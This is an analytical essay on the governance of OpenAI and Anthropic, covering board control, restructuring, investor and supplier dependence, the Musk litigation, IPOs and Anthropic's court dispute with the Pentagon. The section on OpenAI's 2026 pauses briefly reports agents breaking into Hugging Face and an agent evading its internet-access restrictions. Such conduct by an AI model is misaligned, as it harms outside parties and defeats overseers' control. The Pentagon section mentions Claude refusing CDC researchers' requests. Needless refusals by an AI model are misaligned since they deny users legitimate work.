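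It is less certain that money decided the outcome. Many employees liked Altman, and the board explained so little that even Murati, its interim chief executive, turned against it. The staff might have rebelled even if none of them had owned shares. Loyalty and the pending share sale both gave employees reason to support Altman during the same five days, so no one can measure how much each contributed. Microsoft and other investors wanted Altman back, but it is less clear how much they influenced the choice of new directors.

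The board's reasons are also disputed. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) points out that a law firm that investigated for the new board found a breakdown in trust and no decisive concern about safety. Much like the auditors in Gujarat, the firm worked for a client with an interest in the answer, and OpenAI published only a summary. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had misled the board several times, including about the company's safety processes. In a deposition for Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever described a 52-page memo he had written for the independent directors, which accused Altman of lying and setting executives against one another.

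In November 2023, investors and staff showed that the board could not use its strongest power against their wishes, and later directors almost certainly noticed. If the law firm was right, the decision that investors and staff overturned was not about safety.

### Investment on condition of restructuring

Less than a year later, investors began to make their funding conditional on the restructuring. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion, and according to press reports the investors could reclaim their money if it did not convert to a for-profit within two years. In March 2025 the Japanese investment group SoftBank agreed to lead a round of up to $40 billion, which could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. Keeping the old structure could therefore have cost OpenAI up to $20 billion in funding, less whatever it could have raised elsewhere.

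OpenAI also had some power over its investors. In the 2024 round it asked them not to fund several of its rivals, which only a company with eager investors can do. But its plans required so much money that few other investors could have replaced SoftBank.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to make its business a public benefit corporation in which the nonprofit would be a large shareholder without control. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it operates, could challenge this in court because they supervise charitable assets. After talks with both offices, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control. SoftBank went ahead with its investment anyway, which suggests investors cared more about owning ordinary shares with uncapped profits than about who appointed the directors.

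OpenAI completed the recapitalisation on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest. The foundation also received a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the company's value rises more than tenfold over 15 years. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft, and in return Microsoft gave up its right to be offered OpenAI's new computing business first.

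The agreement also weakened a power that the nonprofit could have used against Microsoft, its largest investor. Microsoft's licence had originally excluded AGI, and the nonprofit's board alone could declare that OpenAI had built it. Under the new terms, an independent panel must verify such a declaration, and Microsoft keeps rights to later models until 2032.

In other respects the attorneys general strengthened the foundation. It owns only about a quarter of the shares but can appoint and remove every director of the company. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. When the company's directors decide on safety and security, they must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns.

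However, most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law quoted by Stokel-Walker, considers the settlement better than OpenAI's earlier proposals but thinks directors who serve on both boards will find it hard not to be dazzled by potential profits. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board. So does the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Altman or someone he designates still makes the first decision on whether a model is safe enough to release.

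### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk asked the court to undo the restructuring and remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Seeks Ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman as Trial Looms* (2026). His central claim was that he had created a charitable trust by giving money on condition that OpenAI remain open source and a nonprofit. In its motion to end the case before trial, OpenAI (2025) argued that no such trust existed and that Musk could not have enforced one anyway, because he had not made the cash donations himself. Most of his money had passed through donor-advised funds, accounts that legally own the gifts but usually follow the donor's advice.

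The judge rejected the motion. She held that a donor may sue to enforce the purpose of a gift, and that Musk did not lose that right by giving through an intermediary. A jury would have to decide whether he had attached conditions. She also thought there was enough evidence for a trial on whether Microsoft knew it was helping OpenAI breach its duties, citing Scott's email and the meeting notes. If other courts follow her reasoning, a large donor can hold a nonprofit to its founding promises long after it has spent the money.

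On 18 May 2026 a nine-member jury in Oakland took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. According to Fortune (2026), she said a substantial amount of evidence supported the finding, which will make an appeal harder.

The jurors found that the claims had been filed too late, and the verdict form required them to stop there. They therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had broken a promise or, as Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* notes, whether Microsoft had helped it do so. OpenAI won without a ruling that its restructuring was consistent with its founding purpose.

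The lawsuit continues. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, which follows the case into August 2026, reports that Musk had asked for a separate final judgment on the claims he lost so that he could appeal at once, but the judge had not granted it and Musk had not filed an appeal. In a second phase, on competition law, Musk and his AI company, xAI, claim that OpenAI and Microsoft harmed rivals through exclusive licensing and computing arrangements and through limits on what OpenAI's investors could fund. The judge has expressed doubt about these claims, given how fiercely AI companies compete, and appointed a mediator in July.

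Musk's companies are also suing OpenAI in Texas over its integration of ChatGPT into Apple's phones. That trial is set for 15 March 2027, according to Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026). Musk now competes with OpenAI, which he once funded, so he has a reason to attack the company whatever it promised him, though this does not change what the emails show.

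### The delayed stock market listing

In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, and on 8 June it confidentially filed for an initial public offering (IPO). Wheatley (2026) reports in *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork* that the company said the listing might be some months away because some things were probably easier to do as a private company. In September Altman ruled out a listing in 2026. The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026) describes the company as prioritizing safety while concern grew over the pace of AI development.

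By December the finances had become a problem too. OpenAI now expects to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). After investors showed less interest than it expected, it cut its planned funding round from $30 billion to at most $20 billion, and its target valuation from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. Annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). Growth stalled only after September, so the shortfall can't explain Altman's original decision to wait, but it makes a quick listing less attractive now.

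OpenAI has also committed to spending about $750 billion on computing by the end of the decade, 15 times its annualised revenue. It can't pay for that without much faster growth or more outside money. Its suppliers and investors depend on it in turn. OpenAI is a major customer of Oracle and Nvidia, and SoftBank's shares fell sharply after the report on OpenAI's revenue, according to dpa-AFX's *'WSJ': OpenAI schafft interne Umsatzziele nicht*.

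### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI twice stopped important work in the months when it was preparing to go public. On 18 August, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on models close to deployment. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In late September, after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests.

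A company whose investors controlled its safety decisions would probably not have paused while raising money. Still, the pauses are weaker evidence of independence than they might seem. They followed public incidents that had brought investigations and bad publicity, so carrying on could also have cost OpenAI and its investors money. OpenAI ended September with more than $130 billion on its balance sheet and could afford to wait. No one outside the company knows how much the pauses cost. OpenAI released another model, GPT-6.2, that autumn, and the people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal blamed the slow sales largely on that model's disappointing debut.

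### Did funders capture OpenAI?

The argument that investors captured OpenAI is strongest for the profit cap. The cap was meant to send most of the money to the nonprofit, for the benefit of humanity, if AGI made enormous sums. Investors wanted the cap removed, made their funding conditional on a restructuring, and received ordinary shares.

A simplified calculation shows what the nonprofit gave up. Suppose that OpenAI eventually pays its owners a total of *V* billion dollars, and that investors and employees could have kept the first 250 under the old cap. The nonprofit would have received *V* − 250. With 26% of the shares it receives 0.26 × *V*. The two are equal when

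*V* = 250 / 0.74 ≈ 338

The foundation does better with shares only if OpenAI is worth less than $338 billion. At $2 trillion, it would receive $520 billion from its shares, compared with $1,750 billion under the old cap. These figures assume combined caps of $250 billion. The actual caps were higher and grew with later investments, which raises the break-even point, while the foundation's warrant would recover part of the difference. Even so, the foundation has given up much of its claim on an extreme success, the outcome the cap was designed for, in exchange for a larger share of a moderate one.

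OpenAI says a cap on returns made sense when one organisation might dominate AGI, but makes less sense now that many compete. Its rivals offer investors and employees uncapped shares, so OpenAI might have had to do the same even if no single funder had insisted. Brockman's notes and the plan of February 2022 also show that management wanted a more conventional company before the investors of 2024 and 2025 arrived. Those investors set a deadline and a price for a change that management already favoured. Because they did not start the change, this is at most a partial case of capture, and Lessig's "dependence corruption" describes it better.

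Nonprofit control, however, survived because the attorneys general intervened. OpenAI's management had proposed giving it up. The charter could not have stopped them, because OpenAI had written it and nobody outside had a clear right to enforce it. The attorneys general had their own legal powers and did not need OpenAI's money. Their intervention is the clearest case in this history of someone outside the company successfully defending one of its founding rules.

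No public evidence shows that Microsoft, SoftBank or any other investor asked OpenAI to weaken a safety commitment. Compliance with investors' unstated wishes would leave little evidence, so the question remains open, but a claim of capture lacks its most important evidence. The pauses don't settle the question either, because OpenAI's management chose them. The foundation's new powers will matter most when its directors want to stop something that management, employees and investors all want to continue. The last board to attempt that gave way within five days, and OpenAI's employees and investors have far more money at stake now.

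## Anthropic and its investors: limited votes, large supply contracts

Seven people who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. They have since built elaborate safeguards against investor control. Amazon and Google together own more than a quarter of Anthropic's shares and have no ordinary voting rights. But both also rent computers to Anthropic under contracts worth more than $230 billion, and limits on voting do not reduce Anthropic's dependence on them as suppliers.

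### A benefit corporation and a trust

The first defence is Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that its purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Its directors must consider this purpose, stockholders' returns, and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct.

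Stavros Gadinis, a law professor quoted by Boston 25 News, uses Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to explain the difference this makes. Musk offered so much more than the company seemed to be worth that its directors had a duty to sell, whatever they thought of him as an owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered more than the price.

The law therefore allows Anthropic's directors to put the public first, but it gives them little reason to do so. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* concedes that the legal form doesn't make directors accountable to anyone besides stockholders, or align their incentives with the public's. Anthropic created the trust in 2023 to fill this gap. The trust has five seats, and its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. The trust owns a single Class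 T share, which has no financial value but lets it elect and remove directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly, so it would have to persuade the directors to do so or replace them.

Before Anthropic sold shares to the public, the trust was entitled to elect a majority of the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), describes a seven-seat board. The trust elected four directors, holders of common stock elected two (the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela, the president), and holders of preferred stock elected one. But one of the trust's directors resigned in May 2026, and the trust still hadn't replaced him in early October. That left three directors on each side, and the charter let the chief executive break most ties. So for more than four months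 the trust's directors couldn't outvote the others on most matters, although the trust could have changed this by filling the seat.

Investors had more power under an earlier charter, which required certain decisions to be approved by either 61% of the directors or the director elected by preferred stockholders. A secret agreement listed these decisions. The trust's four directors out of seven would have made up only 57% of the board, so they could not have taken those decisions alone. In the newer charter, loops found no such rule, but thinks another unpublished agreement probably still gives the investors' director some powers.

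### Five classes of shares

Anthropic made its prospectus public on 26 October 2026 and priced its shares on 18 November. The prospectus describes five classes of stock, of which the public could buy only Class A.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | No |
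| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| N | Mainly strategic partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The trust | Election of the trust's directors | No |

Class F is a single share that keeps its 50.1% of the vote however many Class A shares Anthropic issues. A founder could give away 98% of his or her stock and still have a say in how the Class F share is voted, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. A majority of the founders decides how to vote it. Without a majority, it is voted in the same proportions as the public's Class A shares. The share expires only after the founders' joint company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

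The founders added this share late. Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compared seven drafts of the prospectus and found that the first had no founder share and left control with the trust. Two people familiar with the plan said in The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* that the extra votes would help insulate the founders from outside shareholders.

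Anthropic's share classes give its founders a much larger share of the votes than of the stock. About 13.2 billion shares were outstanding after the offering. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026) lists 1.92 billion for Amazon and 1.79 billion for Google's parent, Alphabet. If every share had one vote, those two companies would have roughly 28% of the votes, and the founders, with about 1.7 billion shares, would have roughly 13%. Under the actual rules, the founders have a majority even without their Class A shares. Amazon and Alphabet can't gain votes by buying more Class N stock, which becomes Class A only when they sell it to an unaffiliated buyer.

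### Who can outvote whom

Any four of the seven founders can outvote everyone else on general questions, such as shareholder proposals. Control of the board is more evenly divided. Boston 25 News reports that the trust elects three directors on its own, and the other shareholders, which in practice means the founders, elect another three. The trust also nominates the seventh, but it can't appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. Nasdaq, where the shares trade, normally requires independent directors on this committee. KSL reports that Anthropic used an exemption to put Daniela Amodei on it.

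The trust elects a majority of the board only if the committee accepts its fourth choice. If the committee rejected every candidate, the board would split three against three, and if the new charter kept the old rule on ties, Dario Amodei would have the deciding vote. The founders also can't put an ally in the seventh seat unless the trust nominates them. In a dispute over dismissing the chief executive or withholding a profitable model, the seventh director could decide the outcome.

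Before the listing, the charter gave the trust all four seats, so going public seems to have weakened the trust, though an unpublished voting agreement may already have limited its choices. The trust does have some influence over safety. In October, the board's safety and risk committee consisted of two directors whom the trust had elected, and Anthropic must notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

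Stockholders may also be able to abolish the trust. Its designers explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that the ways to amend it include a vote by a supermajority of stockholders. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (AI Lab Watch) objected that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. A paper described in Fortune (2026) rates Anthropic's structure above OpenAI's but says that a supermajority of investors can terminate the trust.

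It is hard to establish exactly how the trust could be overruled or dissolved. Under the charter, nobody can convert the Class T share into ordinary stock without the trust's consent. loops therefore concluded that the power to dissolve the trust must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published by 7 October. After the prospectus came out, thezvi concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, they, not outside investors, are now the main threat to the trust.

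The need for employees' support offers some protection, because their Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. But OpenAI's staff overwhelmingly supported their chief executive against the board in 2023, and Anthropic's might do the same.

The trust agreement lets the company, and groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough, go to court to defend the trust. Both have a financial interest in the outcome, unlike the attorneys general who defended nonprofit control at OpenAI.

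The trust should become stronger once the founders leave and Class F expires. The board will then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, an old defence against hostile takeovers. thezvi expects the trust to run Anthropic from that point. Nobody knows when this will happen, because the founder share has no fixed end date.

### What Anthropic owes its suppliers

Training and running AI models requires enormous numbers of specialised chips, and Anthropic rents much of this capacity from companies that also invest in it. Bercea's *Anthropic IPO* reports that Anthropic's spending commitments came to about $900.9 billion in the final prospectus, and lists the four largest named suppliers.

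| Supplier | Commitment | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $17 billion |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | About $40 billion |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11 billion |
| Microsoft | At least $47.2 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $7 billion |

The averages assume even payments, and SpaceXAI's also assumes that Anthropic pays the full amount over three years. No supplier dominates by total value, since even Google accounts for only 13% of the commitments. But over the next few years Anthropic may depend most on SpaceXAI, a subsidiary of Musk's SpaceX that develops its own AI models.

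Most of these obligations are new. In the first five months of 2026, Anthropic signed or amended agreements with minimum payments of about $417 billion. The commitments kept growing while it prepared to go public. Anthropic's minimum commitment to Microsoft was $31 billion in October, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes, and $47.2 billion three weeks later. The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic might have to pay under arrangements without fixed amounts, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026).

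Anthropic can't cancel most of its cloud contracts, and it must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity. If the suppliers are bound as firmly, none of them can withdraw mid-contract because it dislikes a safety rule. The probability that a funder leaves, *p* in the formula for what a rule costs, would then be low until the contract came up for renewal. But fixed payments also make caution more expensive, even if no supplier ever mentions a safety commitment. If Anthropic withheld a model and lost sales, it would still have to pay for the computers it had planned to run the model on.

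For now Anthropic could afford a short pause. It had $131.65 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and raised about $105 billion for itself in November, before fees. Its annualized revenue in October was $81 billion. If it withheld a model and lost a third of its revenue for three months, it would lose $6.75 billion, about 3% of the June balance and November proceeds combined.

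A pause lasting years would be different. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) puts Anthropic's commitments at more than $70 billion over the next 12 months and more than $450 billion by 2030, nearly twice the money it had in June and raised in November combined. That is between five and six times its annualised revenue, still a much lighter burden than OpenAI's.

### Suppliers who own shares

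Several suppliers invested in Anthropic as it agreed to buy from them. In November 2025, Microsoft promised to invest up to $5 billion and the chipmaker Nvidia up to $10 billion. In the same deal, Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025). That purchase is at least six times the size of Microsoft's investment.

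Suppliers bought shares again in the offering a year later. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz report in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* that Anthropic and its founders raised $107.3 billion in total. About a quarter of this, $26 billion, came from a separate sale of non-voting shares to seven companies. Google and Nvidia took about $10 billion each, and AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC bought the rest. All seven make, supply or rent out computing hardware, so some of them may get their money back as payment for chips and computing.

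Amazon has also offered Anthropic financing. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* cites Amazon's quarterly report from July 2026, which showed $15 billion left on a facility that expires 30 months after a "liquidity event". If the November listing counts as one, the facility will expire around May 2029.

These investments also make the suppliers depend on Anthropic. At the offering price, Amazon's stake was worth about $159 billion and Google's about $149 billion, more than the minimum each will receive under its supply contract. Amazon raised the value of its Anthropic preferred stock by $50.5 billion in one quarter of 2026. If either company cut off Anthropic's computing, it would lose a large customer and damage one of its own most valuable holdings. SpaceX, which did not buy non-voting shares in November, would lose up to $120.5 billion in sales by driving Anthropic away, but it may care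 less about Anthropic's share price.

Anthropic's suppliers probably want different things from its safety rules, and some may have mixed interests themselves. They sell it computing and own its stock, so they gain when it trains larger models and finds more customers. But Google and SpaceXAI also compete with it, and a rule that delayed Claude could help their own models. Differences among the suppliers would leave Anthropic freer to keep its own rules.

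### Which partners Anthropic could replace

Anthropic could probably replace any single investor. Buyers wanted nearly seven times as many shares as it offered, and Google's $10 billion was less than a tenth of the money raised. An investor that would invest only if Anthropic dropped a safety commitment would have had little leverage in November, because others were waiting to buy. This could change if AI stocks fell sharply, and they were already falling in the week of the sale.

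Computing capacity is harder to replace. Anthropic needed more of it in the third quarter of 2026 and spent $5 billion on short-term supply, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). This spending turned the previous quarter's operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million, even though revenue rose by 47%.

Anthropic's emergency purchases of computing capacity ran at $5 billion a quarter, or $20 billion a year, which is more than its average yearly payment to Google. So Anthropic can find a great deal of capacity within months if it accepts a large cost, and Microsoft, at about $7 billion a year, looks replaceable. SpaceXAI may be harder to replace because it might supply twice as much as those purchases did. Other developers would also be competing for any spare capacity, and some of the short-term supply may have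 come from companies Anthropic already relied on. Google and Amazon supply chips of their own design, so Anthropic would have to adapt software to move work to other chips.

The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026) quotes a warning in the prospectus that some of Anthropic's suppliers rely on outside lenders to buy chips and build data centres. If that financing became scarce, Anthropic might receive its computing capacity late or pay more for it. It would then depend more heavily on its richest suppliers, which are also its largest corporate shareholders.

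Customers are a smaller but still significant source of dependence. Five of them provided 25% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*. That is about $8.3 billion, or an average of 5% of revenue per customer, though the largest may be well above that. Anthropic would lose 5% of its revenue if one average customer left over a usage restriction and none of the income was replaced, and a quarter would be at risk if all five objected to the same restriction.

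Anthropic had 11,900 customers paying at least $100,000 a year by September, up from about 1,500 at the end of 2025. This growth makes the loss of a large customer easier to survive. But it doesn't count as replacing the lost money in the formula, because Anthropic would have gained most of the new customers even if the large one had stayed.

### Freedom from shareholders or power for the founders

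Defenders of the structure can point out that Anthropic disclosed its risks to investors before they bought shares. In its prospectus, which Reuters saw early and describes in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, Anthropic warns that its governance may lead to decisions that conflict with shareholders' financial interests, even in the long term, and that it may delay or abandon profitable opportunities. Shareholders who object to a safety decision can't vote the founders out, and a supplier can't buy enough shares to do so.

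The founders have also promised to give away 80% of their stock, which reduces what they gain from a higher share price. Before they had the extra votes, they were willing to risk losing a major customer when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's contract terms.

Critics worry about the power the structure gives the founders. Each founder held stock worth about $20 billion at the offering price, and would still have about $4 billion after giving away 80%. They could still gain by weakening a safety commitment to make the company grow faster. The trust exists to stop this, but the founders can obstruct its choice of the director who would give it a board majority.

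The trustees' expertise is another concern. In late October, Lichtenberg listed four trustees: the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty. All four are independent and distinguished, but none is known mainly for work on AI safety. thezvi calls the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Trustees who rely on Anthropic's staff to explain a technical risk would find it hard to overrule the staff on it.

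The share classes also do not protect Anthropic from competition. A founder with a permanent voting majority can ignore an angry shareholder more easily than a rival that is taking customers. According to thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will slow its development only if the whole industry does, and expects to lose to its rivals unless its AI helps build better AI. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Boston 25 News that competition from less restricted Chinese models might make American companies reconsider their own restrictions.

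Kreps thinks the real test will come if the public benefit becomes costly. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, too recently to provide much evidence. Gadinis expects the listing to help outsiders judge, because a public company has to disclose more and answer investors' questions. Anthropic's accounts should show the loss of a major supplier or customer after a dispute over safety, but they are unlikely to reveal whether the company changed its behaviour in advance to avoid one.

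## Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's contract terms

In February 2026 the American government told Anthropic to drop two of its usage restrictions or lose its military business. Anthropic refused, and the government then tried to drive away its other customers. Two federal courts have examined the dispute, so the public knows far more about it than about most disputes between suppliers and customers. Much of the detail comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out largely undisputed facts.

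### Two restrictions in a military contract

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, also used Claude Gov, Anthropic's models for national security work. The Pentagon's security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

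Military users had looser terms than ordinary customers. By January 2026 the usage policy for them allowed using Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, carry out offensive cyber operations and collect some kinds of intelligence. But it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. These restrictions existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used its models and had no technical way to enforce the policy.

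In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon said Anthropic must first remove every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of the restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

For the next three months, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, exchanged emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei wrote that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. He argued that a promise to obey the law would not be enough to address surveillance, because AI made things possible that "existing law was not written to address". He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

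On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, made the demand a general policy in a memorandum on AI strategy, which instructed officials to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services. After that, officials could hardly make an exception for Anthropic without contradicting him.

### Ultimatum and refusal

Amodei met Hegseth on 24 February. By Anthropic's undisputed account, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised them, and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop the Pentagon, its partners and other agencies from working with it. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without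 the restrictions. This second threat implied that the Pentagon needed Claude, which conflicted with calling its supplier a risk.

On 26 February Amodei said that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Agencies including the Treasury, the State Department and NASA soon began cutting off access to Claude.

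Hegseth signed formal designations on 3 March under two laws. The first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military computer systems. Congress passed it in 2010 because it feared that hostile actors could tamper with technology the military bought. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and lets federal agencies exclude contractors and subcontractors that pose a supply chain risk.

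Lawfare explains that challenges under the 2018 law go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March, one there and one in California.

Negotiations continued after the designations. On 4 March Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that "we are very close here". Two days earlier, he had described Anthropic as a hostile party and an unacceptable threat to national security in the memorandum that justified the designation.

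### Judge Lin: unlawful retaliation

Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against nearly all of them on 27 August. Under § 3252, a supply chain risk is the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. She concluded that the definition covered covert acts, such as hiding malicious code in software, but not a company's open argument over contract terms.

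The government's evidence was a four-page memorandum in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it can't access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model first. The government offered nothing to rebut this and instead argued that it could no longer trust Anthropic, whose future models might contain hidden changes. Lin also found that Hegseth had skipped steps the law requires, such as explaining to Congress which milder measures he had considered.

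For its free speech claim, Anthropic had to show that it had spoken on a protected subject, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech, but Lin found that it had not proved this. Anthropic had kept the same two restrictions for two years while the government cleared and praised it. Talk of a supply chain risk began only after the dispute became public, and Michael's memorandum listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one of its reasons.

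She also ruled that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before it acted. She accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another AI supplier, but found everything it did beyond that illegal.

### The appeals court: exclusion upheld

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined him. According to myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, they had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but held that the definition depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They also said they had "no quarrel" with the California ruling.

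Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains how both decisions can stand. The majority accepted that § 3252 requires a bad motive and that Anthropic had none. But it read the 2018 law as covering suppliers who might disrupt military work for any reason, so facts that were insufficient under § 3252 were sufficient under the 2018 law. The majority also asked only whether Hegseth's judgment was reasonable, and resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake.

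Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In her view the 2018 law requires malicious intent just as § 3252 does, so Hegseth had no power to use it against Anthropic. At the hearing in May she had called his decision "a spectacular overreach by the government", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

| Question | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
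|---|---|---|
| Which law did the court apply? | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Must the supplier have a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Why did the government act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Did Anthropic get fair notice? | No, because it had no warning | Yes, because it could contest the decision promptly afterwards |

The two courts' answers on motive are compatible because they concern different laws, but their answers on why the government acted are harder to reconcile. Lin was judging more measures than the appeals court, including Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's boycott, and a government can have a legitimate reason for one measure and a vindictive one for another. But Hegseth made both formal designations on the same day in the same dispute, and the courts disagreed about whether he was responding to Anthropic's speech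 or its refusal.

Lin and the majority also interpreted the same incidents differently. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin noted that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had promptly fixed the problem. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority counted refusals against Anthropic even though the company had since resolved them. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, but the majority thought it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory update it.

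On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably grant the rehearing, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive.

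### Who should decide what the military may do

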